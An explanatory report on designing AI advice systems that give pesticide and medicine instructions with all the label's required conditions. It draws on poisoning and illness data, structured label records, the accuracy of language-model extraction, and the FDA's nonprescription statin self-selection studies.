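EPA required new labels on all foggers manufactured after September 2012. The labels used pictures and put more emphasis on leaving the premises for at least two hours, airing them out for another two hours or until the smell was gone, and using no more foggers than necessary. Liu and colleagues compared illness rates before and after the change. The rates below are yearly cases per 10 million people, and the adjusted ratio compares the two periods after accounting for differences in which states supplied data.

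| Cause | 2007–2012 | 2014–2015 | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 27.0 | 29.5 | 0.91 (0.81–1.02) |
| Stayed inside | 4.0 | 7.0 | 1.39 (1.12–1.71) |
| Came back too early | 4.0 | 4.3 | 0.89 (0.64–1.23) |
| Did not air enough | 2.6 | 4.5 | 1.36 (0.89–2.07) |
| Used too many foggers | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.43 (0.26–0.71) |

The overall rate did not fall significantly. The raw rate rose, but California and New York, which report few cases for their size, had no data for 2015, and their absence raised the average. The confidence interval for the adjusted ratio runs from a 19 percent fall to a 2 percent rise, which is compatible with a modest benefit but makes a large one in those years unlikely.

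The study could have missed an improvement for several reasons. Some foggers in use in 2014 and 2015 probably still had the old label. The follow-up covered only three years, and four of the ten states lacked data for 2014 or 2015, though leaving those states out barely changed the results. The study also had no count of fogger users, so it divided cases by the whole population. If fogger use grew faster than the population, the rates after the label change are too high. But growth in use would tend to raise the rates for every cause, so it cannot by itself explain why illness from staying inside rose by 39 percent while illness from using too many cans fell by more than half.

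Liu and colleagues think the simpler statements and pictures about the number of foggers may have worked. Cost and convenience may also matter, since using fewer cans saves money and leaving home for hours is a nuisance. Three conditions got more emphasis, but illness fell significantly for only one. Developers therefore can't assume that users will follow a condition just because the answer includes it.

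The labels also had gaps. Some people aired their homes for the recommended time or longer and still fell ill. Others breathed in the insecticide when they went in to open the windows, and the labels gave no guidance on how to do that safely. An advice system that repeated every label condition correctly would still have these gaps.

### Pest strips and spray drift

Unlike a fogger, which releases an obvious cloud of insecticide, a pest strip looks harmless. It is a piece of resin that slowly releases dichlorvos vapour for up to four months. *Acute Illness Associated with Use of Pest Strips* (Tsai, Sievert and colleagues, 2014) reports 31 cases in seven US states and Canada between 2000 and mid-2013. In 20 of them the user had not followed the label, and 18 of those involved putting a strip where people spent four or more hours a day. For the other 11, there was too little information to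 tell whether the user had followed the label.

There were very few cases, 31 in more than 13 years, and only five were worse than mild. An answer about pest strips still needs to include the four-hour limit, because few people would guess it and a kitchen or bedroom with insects is a natural place to hang a strip.

The labels also differed between sizes and brands. Not all of them advised against using the larger strips in small spaces, and some listed offices as suitable, although people usually spend more than four hours a day in one. Developers therefore have to rank each product's conditions separately. When a label contradicts itself, as some of these did about offices, it is safer to mark the stricter reading as required.

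Drift is pesticide that moves beyond the area the applicator meant to treat. *Acute Pesticide Illnesses Associated with Off-Target Pesticide Drift from Agricultural Applications* (Lee, Mehler and colleagues, 2011) reports 643 drift events in 11 states from 1998 to 2006, which made 2,945 people ill. Investigators had information on violations for 299 events and found at least one violation in 220 of them (74 percent), but did not establish that every violation caused the drift. In the other 79, people fell ill although investigators found no violation.

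The ranking of causes depends on whether one counts events or people. The researchers could identify contributing factors for 164 events:

| Contributing factor | Events | People who fell ill |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness near houses, roads or other fields | 79 | 147 |
| Wind or other weather | 75 | 902 |
| Badly sealed fumigation site | 9 | 931 |

Fumigants are pesticides that act as gases, and applicators often seal the treated soil under a tarp. Bad seals were a factor in only nine events, but those events included 60 percent of the people in this group. A frequency rating based on events would rank bad seals far below carelessness, so the severity rating has to include how many people one mistake can affect.

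### Medicine errors at home

America's Poison Centers (2026), the association of US poison centres, counted 2,092,689 human exposures in 2024. *Therapeutic Medication Errors in the Non-Healthcare Facility Setting Associated with Hospital Admission* (Nuguri, Kistamgari and colleagues, 2026) reports that 361,402 of that year's exposures were unintentional medication errors, at home or elsewhere, and that 46 people died. National Capital Poison Center's *National poison center statistics, 2024* reports that 83 percent of exposures of all kinds had no more than a minor effect.

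Another reason to rate severity and frequency separately is that the most common medication errors are not the most dangerous. The *2013 Annual Report of the American Association of Poison Control Centers* (Mowry, Spyker and colleagues, 2014) breaks down 289,699 medication errors by type. Accidental double doses made up 28 percent, and "other incorrect dose" 14 percent. Nuguri and colleagues studied 115,071 errors that happened outside healthcare facilities, 96 percent of them in a residence, and were followed by hospital admission between 2000 and 2024. Of these, accidental double doses made up only 14 percent and other incorrect doses 24 percent. Among the 745 people who died, other incorrect doses made up 31 percent. The two sources cover different years and settings, so the comparison is rough.

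Some of the errors correspond to conditions on the label. Doses too close together accounted for 82 of the 745 deaths, and taking more than one product with the same ingredient accounted for 29. Painkillers and related drugs were the main substance in 305 of the deaths. An instruction for a medicine containing acetaminophen must therefore include the interval between doses, the daily maximum and the warning about other products with acetaminophen. The warning is especially hard to guess because a cold remedy doesn't look like a painkiller. Including every condition would not stop someone from picking up the wrong bottle or a relative's pills, which together led to more than a quarter of the admissions.

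For children, measuring the dose is itself a risk. The 2013 report counted 10,391 cases of confused units, about three quarters of which involved children aged 12 or under. Two thirds of the 5,892 errors with dispensing cups involved children aged five or under. An answer about a child's liquid medicine should therefore give the dose in millilitres and say what to measure it with.

The same mistake can also do much more harm with one drug than with another. *Therapeutic errors involving diabetes medications reported to United States poison centers* covers 157,623 errors from 2000 to 2021, about 10 percent of which led to a serious medical outcome. Insulin had the highest rate of serious outcomes, but metformin accounted for 10 of the 17 deaths. Developers who gave "do not take twice" the same severity rating for all diabetes drugs would miss these differences.

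### What the counts leave out

None of these studies counted the people who used a product correctly, so none of them measured how often users break a condition. The number of reported cases is roughly a product of four quantities:

reported cases = uses × share of users who break the condition × chance that this makes someone ill × chance that someone reports it

Suppose that in 100,000 uses of a product, users break condition A 20 percent of the time, and one breach in 1,000 causes illness. They break condition B 1 percent of the time, and one breach in 50 causes illness. Each condition produces 20 illnesses, although users break A twenty times as often. A developer who uses illness counts to judge how often users break each condition will therefore overestimate how common the more dangerous mistakes are relative to the milder ones.

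Reporting is also patchy. Calvert, Beckman and colleagues (2016) describe their figures for 12 states in *Acute Occupational Pesticide-Related Illness and Injury* as minimum estimates, because many people never see a doctor, doctors often don't recognize pesticide illness, and many diagnosed cases go unreported. Washington's rate among agricultural workers was 95.9 per 100,000, compared with 18.6 for all the states together. Better counting probably explains part of the gap, since Washington had 3.75 full-time surveillance staff and the other states averaged 1.3. Lee and colleagues cite survey data suggesting that the true poisoning rate among farm workers may be ten times the recorded one.

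Some reported cases may also have been illnesses that pesticides didn't cause, since headache and nausea have many causes and doctors rarely test for pesticides. Liu and colleagues left out 3,638 people who had reported fewer than two symptoms, but among the cases that state programmes graded, only 6 percent were "definite", with objective evidence of both exposure and illness. Another 74 percent were "possible", which generally meant that the evidence came from the patient's own account.

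All these systems record people who become ill soon after exposure, so the largest gap in their data is other kinds of harm. Someone who picks tomatoes a day after spraying, or sprays up to the edge of a stream, will almost never appear in them. A high count is therefore a good reason to move a condition up the ranking, but a low or zero count isn't a reason to move it down. For harm to water or from residues on food, developers have to rely on the regulator's risk assessment.

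### California's minimum list

Developers don't have to start from nothing, because California already prescribes what a human adviser must write down. Under Public.Law's *Food and Agricultural Code section 12003*, an agricultural pest control adviser must put every recommendation in writing. It must include, where applicable:

- the name and dosage of each pesticide, or a description of another method;
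- each pest to be controlled;
- the owner or operator, the location and the acreage;
- the crop or site;
- the suggested schedule, time or conditions for the application;
- a warning of possible damage that the adviser reasonably should have known about;
- the adviser's signature, address and business, and the date.

The property's operator must receive a signed copy before the application. If the adviser recommends a pesticide, the dealer and the applicator must get copies too, so two more people have a chance to notice a mistake.

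In the Chuzhou sesame case, an adviser filling in the list would have had to write "fomesafen" and "sesame" on the same page and then consider what damage to warn about. An advice system could work through the same items before it shows a rate, and ask for the missing information or stop if any item is empty.

The duty applies to specific advice. The *Food and Agricultural Code* defines a recommendation as instruction or advice about a particular application on a particular piece of property. It excludes a summary that does not specify a use for a designated pest, provided the summary doesn't conflict with the label. The same line would suit an advice system. "What is Reflex for?" needs no acreage, but "How much do I put on my beans?" needs the whole list. (Home products are outside the law, and whether it could apply to software is a question of legal responsibility.)

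Section 12003 is incomplete as a list of label conditions because it doesn't name the pre-harvest interval, the restricted-entry interval, the yearly maximum or protective equipment. Some of these could go under its item on schedule and conditions, and the state's director of pesticide regulation may require further information. A separate rule, in the California Department of Pesticide Regulation's *Pest Control Operations* (2024), covers the notice that the operator must receive before an application. It lists the restricted-entry interval and any label requirement to post signs or warn people orally. Together, the two rules make a reasonable minimum for farm pesticides, and the ranking then adds any conditions particular to the product.

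### Whether more conditions make each one less noticeable

People skim, so a user given ten conditions may miss the one that matters, and a complete answer could be more dangerous than a short one. Experiments on wording and layout can measure the size of this effect, but some arithmetic shows when it would justify leaving a condition out.

Suppose an answer has three conditions, the user has an 80 percent chance of noticing each, and missing one causes 10 points of expected harm. With a fourth condition, the chance of noticing each falls to 75 percent. This adds 3 × 10 × 0.05, or 1.5 points, of expected harm from the first three. The fourth condition prevents 0.75 times the harm of missing it, so it is worth adding if that harm is more than 2 points, a fifth of the harm of missing one of the others.

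If the answer already has twelve such conditions and a thirteenth lowers the probability from 50 to 45 percent, the loss is 6 points. The new condition is then worth adding only if it prevents more than 13 points of harm, so it would have to matter more than any of the conditions already there. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever each addition takes some attention from all the rest. The objection is therefore a weak reason to leave out a fourth condition, but a strong reason not to copy out the label.

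Developers can also shorten the answer without dropping anything the user needs. If the system knows the size of the home, "use one fogger" can replace a rule about cubic feet. A grower with no stream or pond nearby doesn't need the minimum distance from water. Conditions that aren't required can go behind a link or at the end.

Some uses will still have too many required conditions for a short answer. Soil fumigation is probably one, because a single bad seal can expose many people. For these uses, a short answer should not give the rate. It can instead tell the user which parts of the label to read, or refer the question to a licensed adviser.

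## Turning a label into a record that software can check

After choosing the conditions that must accompany an instruction, developers have to store them. If they store only the label's text, the language model has to reread it for every question. It could miss a condition each time, and nobody checks the result before the user sees it.

The alternative is a condition record, a structured entry that holds one permitted use of a product and all the conditions that limit it. A person can check the record once, and the system can then use it for thousands of answers. If a grower wants to spray again after five days and the record sets a minimum interval of seven, ordinary software can compare the two numbers and reject the request. Some details won't fit into fields, so the system should keep the label's text as well.

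### Why the label text is hard to use directly

EPA's rules fix the position of only some parts of a pesticide label, and manufacturers decide where to put the rest. According to EPA's *Benefits of the Adoption of Structured Content and Digital Pesticide Labels* (2023), a white paper on label reform, rates, protective equipment and waiting times are often scattered throughout the label. EPA staff copy these details by hand into risk assessments and update them whenever the label changes. The agency acknowledges that this makes errors more likely.

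A crop's own directions are therefore rarely complete. The required distance from water, for example, may be in a general section that applies to every crop. Label text also varies by state and version, as it does for Reflex, partly because many states must approve a label after EPA does. One of the weed scientists who tested chatbots in GROW's *Battle of the Bots* suggests that the many label versions online contributed to the chatbots' errors.

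### What regulators publish

US medicines have the most developed system. Companies submit drug labels to FDA in a format called Structured Product Labeling, and the National Library of Medicine publishes them on its DailyMed website. The format marks each section, such as dosage or contraindications (reasons not to take the drug), so software can find it easily. But most of the text within a section is ordinary prose. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) built a test set of doses in September 2026 and had to extract them from the prose of labels in openFDA, FDA's public data service. *SIDEKICK* (Ashhad et al., 2026) used a model to extract contraindications from these labels and instructed it to search the entire text, because some appear outside their own section.

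The European Medicines Agency has piloted electronic product information using FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data. In *Integrating Medication Leaflets Utilizing FHIR and an LLM-Based Question-Answer Pipeline*, Kirchsteiger, Heiler and colleagues (2026) note that every medicine in the EU must still have a paper leaflet. They also found that existing FHIR guides mostly treat the leaflet as a document. They wanted separate entries for information such as warnings and interactions, so they used a language model to extract these from the text of Austrian leaflets.

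Pesticide labels are further behind. EPA's *Pesticide Product Label System* is a collection of PDFs. For its *Pesticide Label Warning Search*, the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, downloaded about 93,000 of them in February 2026 and ran text recognition on every file before searching them. EPA began piloting a standard digital label in 2014, but the pilot left the application instructions, which contain most conditions of use, unstructured. Companies and EPA reviewers did the work twice, and EPA dropped the format.

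The 2023 white paper proposed two successors. A "structured label" is a PDF with a fixed order of contents, while a "structured digital label" is a data file that software can search and rearrange. EPA (2025) registered the first products with labels in a new structured layout in March 2025. These products contain metamitron, which thins fruit on apple and pear trees. EPA had worked on the layout with the manufacturer and the Weed Science Society of America (WSSA). Four months later, WSSA (2025) proposed that all labels use the same numbered tables, list crops individually instead of in groups, and end with a list of changes from the previous version.

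Progress since then has mostly been administrative. In *PPDC Label Reform Workgroup (LRWG) Update to Full PPDC*, Dreilinger, Hovinga and Arling (2025) recommended voluntary structured labels first and digital data later, and asked EPA's pesticide advisory committee to replace their workgroup with a new one. The committee's charter then expired. Messina (2026), the director of EPA's pesticide office, told state officials in March that the committee and its workgroups had to stop work until EPA renewed the charter. According to EPA's *Agriculture News and Alerts*, the agency re-established the committee in August 2026 and asked for nominations.

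The European Union may be the first to have machine-readable pesticide labels. *From Paper to Pixels* (Hovinga, 2026), a presentation for the pesticide maker Bayer, lists January 1, 2028 among its European items as the date when digital pesticide labels take effect. Until such data exist, developers who want condition records for pesticides have to make their own.

### Limits on a separate web page

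Some binding conditions appear only in online bulletins. EPA protects endangered species partly through limits that apply only in certain places, which it publishes on the website Bulletins Live! Two. The Minnesota Department of Agriculture's *Bulletins Live! Two* page quotes an example of the label statement that directs users to the site. The statement requires them to obtain any bulletin for the area on the day of the application or within the six months before it, and to follow that bulletin.

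EPA's *Endangered Species Protection Bulletins* explains how to look up the limits on using a pesticide in a particular field. The user finds the field on a map, selects the month of the application and enters the product's EPA registration number. If the field is in a "pesticide use limitation area" for that product, the website shows the limits, which the user can save as a PDF. Most bulletins allow the application under certain conditions, such as weather or equipment requirements, and a few prohibit it. State limits also apply.

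According to EPA, an empty result can mean that no extra limit is necessary at that place and time, or that the agency has not yet finished working out whether one is. A search also finds nothing if the user enters the wrong number from the label, such as the one for a state's special registration. An advice system that treated every empty result as "no local limits" would be overconfident if EPA were still deciding, and wrong if the user had entered the wrong number. The system should confirm that the website shows the right product name, and tell the user only that EPA currently lists no limit.

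The system also has to track dates. EPA's *Bulletins Live! Two Q&A* explains that a bulletin shows the intended month of application but not the day the user downloaded it, so the software has to save the download date. Michigan State University's *Bulletins Live! Two frequently asked questions* advises that one bulletin, obtained as early as January 1, is enough for three applications in July. Under the label statement that Minnesota quotes, a bulletin from January 1 would be too old for a spray on July 20, so it is safer to count back six months from each spray.

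Developers could not simply copy the map, because the Q&A states that users cannot download the areas. The Q&A listed 276 products as of February 2024. Messina reported about 200 completed maps in his March 2026 talk, so the limits are still growing. Since September 2026, EPA has offered email alerts about new and changed areas, which can prompt developers to recheck their records. Someone with an older container whose label doesn't mention the website does not have to check the site, although EPA encourages it.

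### A record for tomatoes

Take a second invented insecticide, with different limits from the one in the first section. Its label allows 1.5 pints per acre on tomatoes in each application, with at most three applications and 4 pints per acre a year. The other conditions are on three different pages. The record brings them together:

| Condition | Value | Unit | Basis | Binds as | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
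| Site | Tomatoes | – | – | Listed crop only | Page 9, line 1 |
| Rate | 1.5 | Pints | Per acre, per application | Maximum | Page 9, line 2 |
| Number of applications | 3 | Applications | Per year | Maximum | Page 9, line 3 |
| Yearly amount | 4 | Pints | Per acre, per year | Maximum | Page 9, line 3 |
| Interval between applications | 7 | Days | From one application to the next | Minimum | Page 9, line 4 |
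| Pre-harvest interval | 5 | Days | From last application to harvest | Minimum | Page 9, line 5 |
| Restricted-entry interval | 24 | Hours | From application to entry without protection | Minimum | Page 3, line 12 |
| Distance from water | 25 | Feet | From sprayed area to water | Minimum | Page 5, line 8 |

Recording the basis of each amount prevents some of the worst mistakes, because "4 pints" could mean per acre or per farm, and per application or per year. "Per year" could mean a calendar year or any twelve months, which matters to a grower who sprays in both December and January. If the label doesn't settle the question, the record should mark it as open.

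The "binds as" column specifies whether a value is a maximum or a minimum, so the software accepts a lower rate but not a shorter interval. The record must include both yearly limits, because three applications at the full rate would exceed 4 pints. The source column lets a reviewer find the original wording quickly.

Other fields apply to the record as a whole:

- **Product and label version:** the EPA registration number and the date EPA accepted this label, for example March 4, 2026.
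- **Place:** the states where the developers have confirmed that this use is allowed, for example Ohio and Indiana.
- **Local limits:** whether the label refers to Bulletins Live! Two.
- **Expiry:** the date after which the system must stop using the record until someone has looked for a newer label.

Most labels have no expiry date, so developers have to set one. But some approvals are temporary. According to Messina, for example, EPA's February 2026 decision on three dicamba weedkillers covers only the next two growing seasons.

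The white paper's appendix could supply further fields. It lists 32 kinds of restriction, including maximum wind speed, soil type and the minimum age of a treated animal. It also allows the same restriction to apply to a whole product, one crop, or one combination of pest, timing and equipment. A product-wide ban, such as the one on Fusilade DX in two New York counties, would then appear in the record for every crop.

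An empty field needs an explanation too. If the pre-harvest interval were blank, the grower might conclude that tomatoes are safe to pick on the day of spraying. The software should distinguish four cases:

| Entry | Meaning | What the system can do |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | The label states that there is none | Tell the user so |
| Not stated | Someone searched the whole label and found nothing | Say that the label is silent, without implying permission |
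| See other document | The label refers to a map, bulletin or website | Look it up or direct the user to it |
| Not checked | Nobody has looked, or the extraction failed | Withhold the instruction if the condition is required |

WSSA wants labels to keep unused rows and mark them "Not Applicable", so that users can stop searching. Without that mark, software can easily confuse a condition that doesn't apply with one it failed to find. In the Austrian project, the model answered "None" when it found nothing in the leaflet, and the program then set any values still missing to "not applicable". A warning that the model overlooked could therefore be recorded as one that the medicine doesn't need.

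### Entering the data by hand or with a model

A trained person can fill in a record accurately, but the work is slow and ongoing. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging FDA Labeling Documents and Large Language Model*, describe extracting side effects from drug labels by hand as laborious, dependent on expertise and hard to keep up to date because the labels change often.

Extracting label information with a language model is much cheaper than having a person do it. In the University of Maryland student project *Project PESTICIDES*, Kwon, Lo and colleagues selected about 5,000 of the more than 360,000 label documents in EPA's collection. They converted these to text and had OpenAI's o4-mini extract the crop, pest, rate and safety information into a database. They had tried more than a dozen models, many of which missed information or made it up. The average cost was 5.4 cents per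 label, or about $270 for all 5,000. If a person needed half an hour per label, the job would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

The students report an overall accuracy above 90 percent in their own tests, but they don't define accuracy in their poster. If 90 percent of individual fields are correct and errors are independent, the chance that all eight fields of the tomato record are correct is 0.9 to the eighth power, or about 43 percent.

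| Accuracy per field | Records with all eight fields correct |
|---|---|
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

Real errors probably cluster in the most difficult labels, which would leave more records free of errors than if they were scattered. If every error fell in the same tenth of the records, the other 90 percent would be perfect. Developers need to know how much the errors cluster, so a test should report both the accuracy per field and the share of completely correct records.

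Kirchsteiger and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 36 fields from each of only ten leaflets, then compared every field with the text by hand. Twenty fields were correct in all ten leaflets, but precautions were correct in only two, interactions in three and side effects in four. The scoring was strict, since one missing item made a whole list wrong. For precautions and interactions, the usual mistake was to separate information that belonged together. In a condition record, that could detach a limit from the situation it applies to.

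The model's output followed the required format every time, even in fields with wrong content. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (2026) also warns that a model can fill every field with the right type of data and still be wrong. Software that checks only the format would accept a pre-harvest interval of seven days instead of five.

Errors can also arise when text is extracted from a label, before the model reads it. *Deep Crop* (Desai, Donthireddi and colleagues, 2025), a student project at Purdue University, compared tools for extracting text from pesticide labels and safety data sheets. On a varied sample of pages scored for text quality, layout and relevance, Microsoft's Azure tool got 97.2 percent, while three free alternatives got between 47.2 and 70.8 percent. If a tool scrambles a table of rates, even an excellent model may match a rate with the wrong crop.

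GPT-4o and o4-mini are several generations old, and current models probably do better. In its 2023 white paper, EPA was not confident that AI could reliably match rates with the right conditions, but it promised to reconsider as the tools improved. More consistent label formatting would also help. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which models extracted safety information from FDA labels effectively, but their performance depended substantially on how consistently the labels were formatted.

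One way to catch errors is to have a model check each value with several narrow questions. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning* used a leading model to check four things about every extracted dose: whether it was a dose of this drug and not an increment or another drug's dose, whether it was the complete dose, what kind of dose it was, and which patients it was for. A dose was kept only if all four answers agreed with the extraction, although doses with no stated patient group were accepted. Doubtful doses could be discarded because the goal was to build a test set. The user of an advice system still needs the pre-harvest interval when the extracted value is doubtful, so a person has to resolve the doubt.

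For most developers, the practical choice is to have a model extract the conditions and a person review them. Software can first confirm that the cited line exists and contains the number, and that the single rate doesn't exceed the yearly maximum. A reviewer then compares each required condition with its source line. If the review catches nine out of ten errors, accuracy per field rises from 90 to 99 percent, and the share of eight-field records that are fully correct rises from 43 to 92 percent. The reviewer will probably catch a smaller share of missing conditions, because there is no source line to compare. Someone has to search the whole label to check each field marked "not stated".

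### When the label itself is unclear

Even an exact copy of a badly written label reproduces the label's faults. In its training for label reviewers, EPA presents a deliberately poor example of directions for a corn weedkiller and explains what is wrong with it. The example mixes requirements with advice. One sentence reads "Careful management of spray drift and tank cleanout is required," which nobody could enforce, because "careful" has no definite meaning. Some prohibitions begin with "DO NOT" and others with "Do not", as though some were more binding. The yearly limit on the active ingredient is 0.04013 pounds per acre, which is more precise than any user can measure.

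EPA's explanation doesn't mention another defect in the example. The example limits the product to 2.73 fluid ounces "in one calendar year" but doesn't say "per acre". The limits on the active ingredient are per acre, so this one almost certainly is too, but a program that copied the sentence would record the limit without an area. The example also limits the amount per calendar year but the number of applications per growing season. It prohibits spraying when wind causes drift, but gives no wind speed for software to compare with a forecast.

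Standard tables would prevent some of these problems, but not all. WSSA's sample label lists a maximum single rate for tomatoes of 0.8 ounces per acre in the spray drift table and 14 fluid ounces in the directions for the crop. The figures are only placeholders, but they show that a label can follow the template and still give contradictory rates. Software that compared the two entries would detect the mismatch.

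Other directions are clear but out of date. In Sprayers 101's *Do Labels Help us Apply Pesticides Properly?*, the Canadian spraying specialist Tom Wolf compared a label from the 1980s with one from about thirty years later and found nearly the same text. Both prohibited a brand of equipment that nobody had made in Canada for about 25 years. Wolf argued in 2018 that users could not follow such directions and still do the job properly. An advice system can't correct them by itself, because an obsolete requirement is still binding. It can report the problem to the manufacturer and keep recommendations out of the required conditions.

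The California Department of Pesticide Regulation (2026) also tells users of Bulletins Live! Two to follow the stricter requirement, but that rule works less well when a sentence is missing words. The strictest reading of the corn example limits the entire farm to 2.73 fluid ounces a year, which would make the product useless. Someone has to ask the manufacturer or EPA what the limit means, and the record should include the answer, its date and the original wording.

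## Finding out the user's situation before answering

Software can check a planned spray against a condition record only if it has the details of the user's situation. The tomato record in the previous section allows three applications a year, so whether a grower can spray today depends on how many they have already made this year. For a medicine, the missing facts are usually the patient's age, weight, pregnancy status, illnesses and other medicines.

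### When to ask

The condition record shows which facts matter. For each required condition, the software can go through these steps and stop at the first one that applies:

1. If the user has already given the fact, or the system can look it up, use it.
2. If every plausible value leads to the same answer, don't ask.
3. If the user can't reliably find out the fact, withhold the instruction and refer the user to someone who can.
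4. If the user can apply the condition correctly from one short sentence, and a mistake would not cause serious harm, state it in the answer, with an "if" where needed.
5. Otherwise, ask.

| Missing fact | What the system does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Crop | Asks | It decides whether the use is lawful |
| Sprays already made this year | Asks | The grower may not know that there is a limit |
| Harvest date | States "Do not pick for five days after spraying" | The grower can plan around it |
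| Stream or pond nearby | States "If there is water nearby, leave 25 feet unsprayed" | The grower can see the water |
| Child's weight, for a painkiller | Asks | The dose depends on it |
| Other medicines taken today | Asks for product names | Few people know all the ingredients |
| Whether ibuprofen is safe with a person's kidney disease | Refers to a doctor | It takes blood tests and judgement |

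The software rarely needs to ask for the harvest date, because the required wait before harvest begins after the spray. But if the grower has mentioned picking on Friday, the software has to check whether Friday is late enough instead of only stating the rule.

The software should ask users for facts they can check rather than conclusions they have to work out. "What else have you taken today?" is a better question than "Are you taking anything else with acetaminophen?" because users may not know what is in a cold remedy. They can read the product names off the boxes, and the software can match the names to ingredients.

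Stored answers also go out of date. A grower's count of applications changes with every spray, and a baby's weight changes within weeks, so each stored fact needs a date after which the system asks again.

Asking too many questions makes some people give up. Suppose 1,000 growers consult a system, and each question makes 5 percent of those remaining leave. Of the growers who leave and guess, 20 percent make a serious mistake. Among those who stay, three well-chosen questions reduce the rate to 5 percent, and ten reduce it to 3 percent.

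| Questions | Growers who stay | Mistakes among them | Mistakes among those who left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 857 | 43 | 29 | 71 |
| 10 | 599 | 18 | 80 | 98 |

(The first total is one lower than the sum of its parts because of rounding.) The longer questionnaire gives better answers to the growers who finish it but leads to more mistakes overall. Even if ten questions prevented every mistake among the growers who stayed, the 80 mistakes among those who left would exceed the total for three questions. A question is worth adding only if it prevents more mistakes among the people who stay than it adds by driving others away. These numbers are invented, and developers would have to measure their own drop-out rate.

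### Choosing a medicine from the label

Makers of nonprescription medicines have studied a version of this problem for decades. They call it self-selection, meaning a buyer's judgement of whether a product suits them. The label states the conditions under which someone should or should not take the drug, and buyers have to apply those conditions to themselves.

Statins, which lower cholesterol, have been the hardest test because high cholesterol has no symptoms and whether a statin is worth taking depends on several facts at once. Merck proposed a nonprescription version of lovastatin for men aged 45 or older and women aged 55 or older who had LDL cholesterol between 130 and 170 mg/dL and at least one other risk factor, such as smoking. People who had certain illnesses or took certain medicines had to avoid it or ask a doctor.

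*A Consumer Use Study of Over-the-Counter Lovastatin* (Melin et al., 2004) tested this in a simulated shop. Of 3,316 people who looked at the product, 1,061 bought and used it during the 26-week study. Only about 10 percent of users met every criterion on the label, though many others came close. FDA's advisers voted against the product in January 2005, and again in December 2007 after Merck revised the label and ran another study.

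The 10 percent figure makes the result look worse than it was, because someone whose cholesterol was slightly outside the range failed the test just as someone with a dangerous drug interaction did. The study also could not show whether people misunderstood the label, didn't know their own cholesterol, or bought the drug despite understanding the label and knowing their cholesterol. A better-worded label would help only with the first problem.

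An AstraZeneca presentation at a 2026 meeting on nonprescription drugs counted five failed attempts to switch statins from prescription to nonprescription sale, according to Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *Increasing Access to Nonprescription Drugs Transcript* (2026), which carries a warning that it may contain errors. PACE-CME's *Online self-assessment to test eligibility for nonprescription statin therapy* (2022) attributes earlier failures to companies' inability to show that only eligible consumers would choose the drug. Pfizer gave up on nonprescription Lipitor in 2015 because people in its trial did not reliably check their cholesterol and act on the result.

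### Letting an application ask the questions

AstraZeneca took a different approach with rosuvastatin, another statin. Users enter their age and other personal details, medical history, medicines, blood pressure and cholesterol values into a web application. The application calculates their risk of heart disease and stroke and gives one of three results: "OK to use", "ask a doctor" or "do not use". Users without recent cholesterol and blood pressure readings have to get them first.

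AstraZeneca sponsored two studies of the app. The first, published in 2021, tested only the decision whether to take the statin. The app's result agreed with a clinician's assessment for more than 95 percent of participants, according to HBW Insight's *In AstraZeneca-Sponsored Study, Digital App Corrects OTC Statin Self-Selection Problem*. The Cleveland Clinic, whose cardiologist Steven Nissen led the research, reports that the app turned away a high percentage of ineligible people.

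The second study, TACTiC, also followed how people used the drug over six months. American College of Cardiology's *TACTiC* (2024) reports that it had 1,196 participants with a median age of 63. The result agreed with a clinician's assessment for 90.7 percent of them at the start (95 percent confidence interval 88.9 to 92.3), and the final outcome during treatment agreed for 98.1 percent. LDL cholesterol fell by an average of 35.5 percent. Twenty-seven people had serious adverse events, none of which the researchers attributed to the drug.

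TACTiC's 90.7 percent measures agreement with a clinician, so it can't be compared directly with lovastatin's 10 percent, which is the share of users who met every criterion on a label. The studies also differed in drug, recruitment and decade, and TACTiC had no comparison group choosing from a label alone. The studies suggest that software can make this choice well, but they don't measure how much better it does than a label.

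TACTiC also concentrated on people likely to be suitable for a statin, as the Cleveland Clinic points out. According to the AstraZeneca presentation, the application had cleared all 1,196 people before they ordered the drug. If that is right, the disagreements were about 111 people who got a statin against the clinician's assessment. The figure would then not include suitable people whom the application wrongly turned away.

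The mix of participants can greatly change how often an application agrees with a clinician. Suppose an application clears every suitable person but also half of the unsuitable ones. Among 1,000 people of whom 950 are suitable, it agrees with a clinician 97.5 percent of the time. If only 200 of the 1,000 are suitable, agreement falls to 60 percent, and two thirds of the people it clears should not have the drug. An advice system has to deal with anyone who uses it, so the 2021 study matters at least as much as TACTiC to people designing one.

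Only 4.1 percent of TACTiC's participants, about 49 people, had limited literacy. FDA expects companies to include people with limited literacy in roughly the same proportion as in the adult population, where they are much more common. The application was also only in English. It could therefore work less well for the people who have the most trouble with labels, and TACTiC included too few of them to show whether it does.

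### FDA's additional-condition rule

FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product With an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024) created a legal route for selling products like this one without a prescription. Buyers must first complete a step that ensures they choose the drug appropriately, use it appropriately, or both. In FDA's main example, buyers answer a questionnaire on a secure website, and the program calculates any risk score for them and decides whether they may buy the drug.

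A government-wide freeze on new rules delayed the start from January to May 27, 2025, according to *Convergence*, a report on an industry conference (Hayes, 2025).

Before adding a questionnaire, companies must provide evidence, usually from consumer studies, that labeling alone is not enough. Many commenters on the draft objected that this makes companies prove a negative. FDA replied that an additional step always restricts access, so it is justified only where people need it. In its economic analysis, the agency estimates the core cost of developing a nonprescription drug at $47.3 million with such a step and $31.1 million without one.

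Developers of an advice system can work in the same order, first testing whether people apply a clearly written condition correctly, then adding a question only where they don't. This works only if the written version is complete. At the conference Hayes describes, the head of FDA's nonprescription drug office said a common problem was companies "cherry-picking the warnings and precautions you like and ignoring the rest."

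Under the rule, the same drug can remain on sale by prescription, so people who cannot complete the step, such as those without internet access, can still get it from a doctor. FDA declined to set how often buyers must repeat the questions, but it gives the example of a questionnaire at the first purchase and again every three months.

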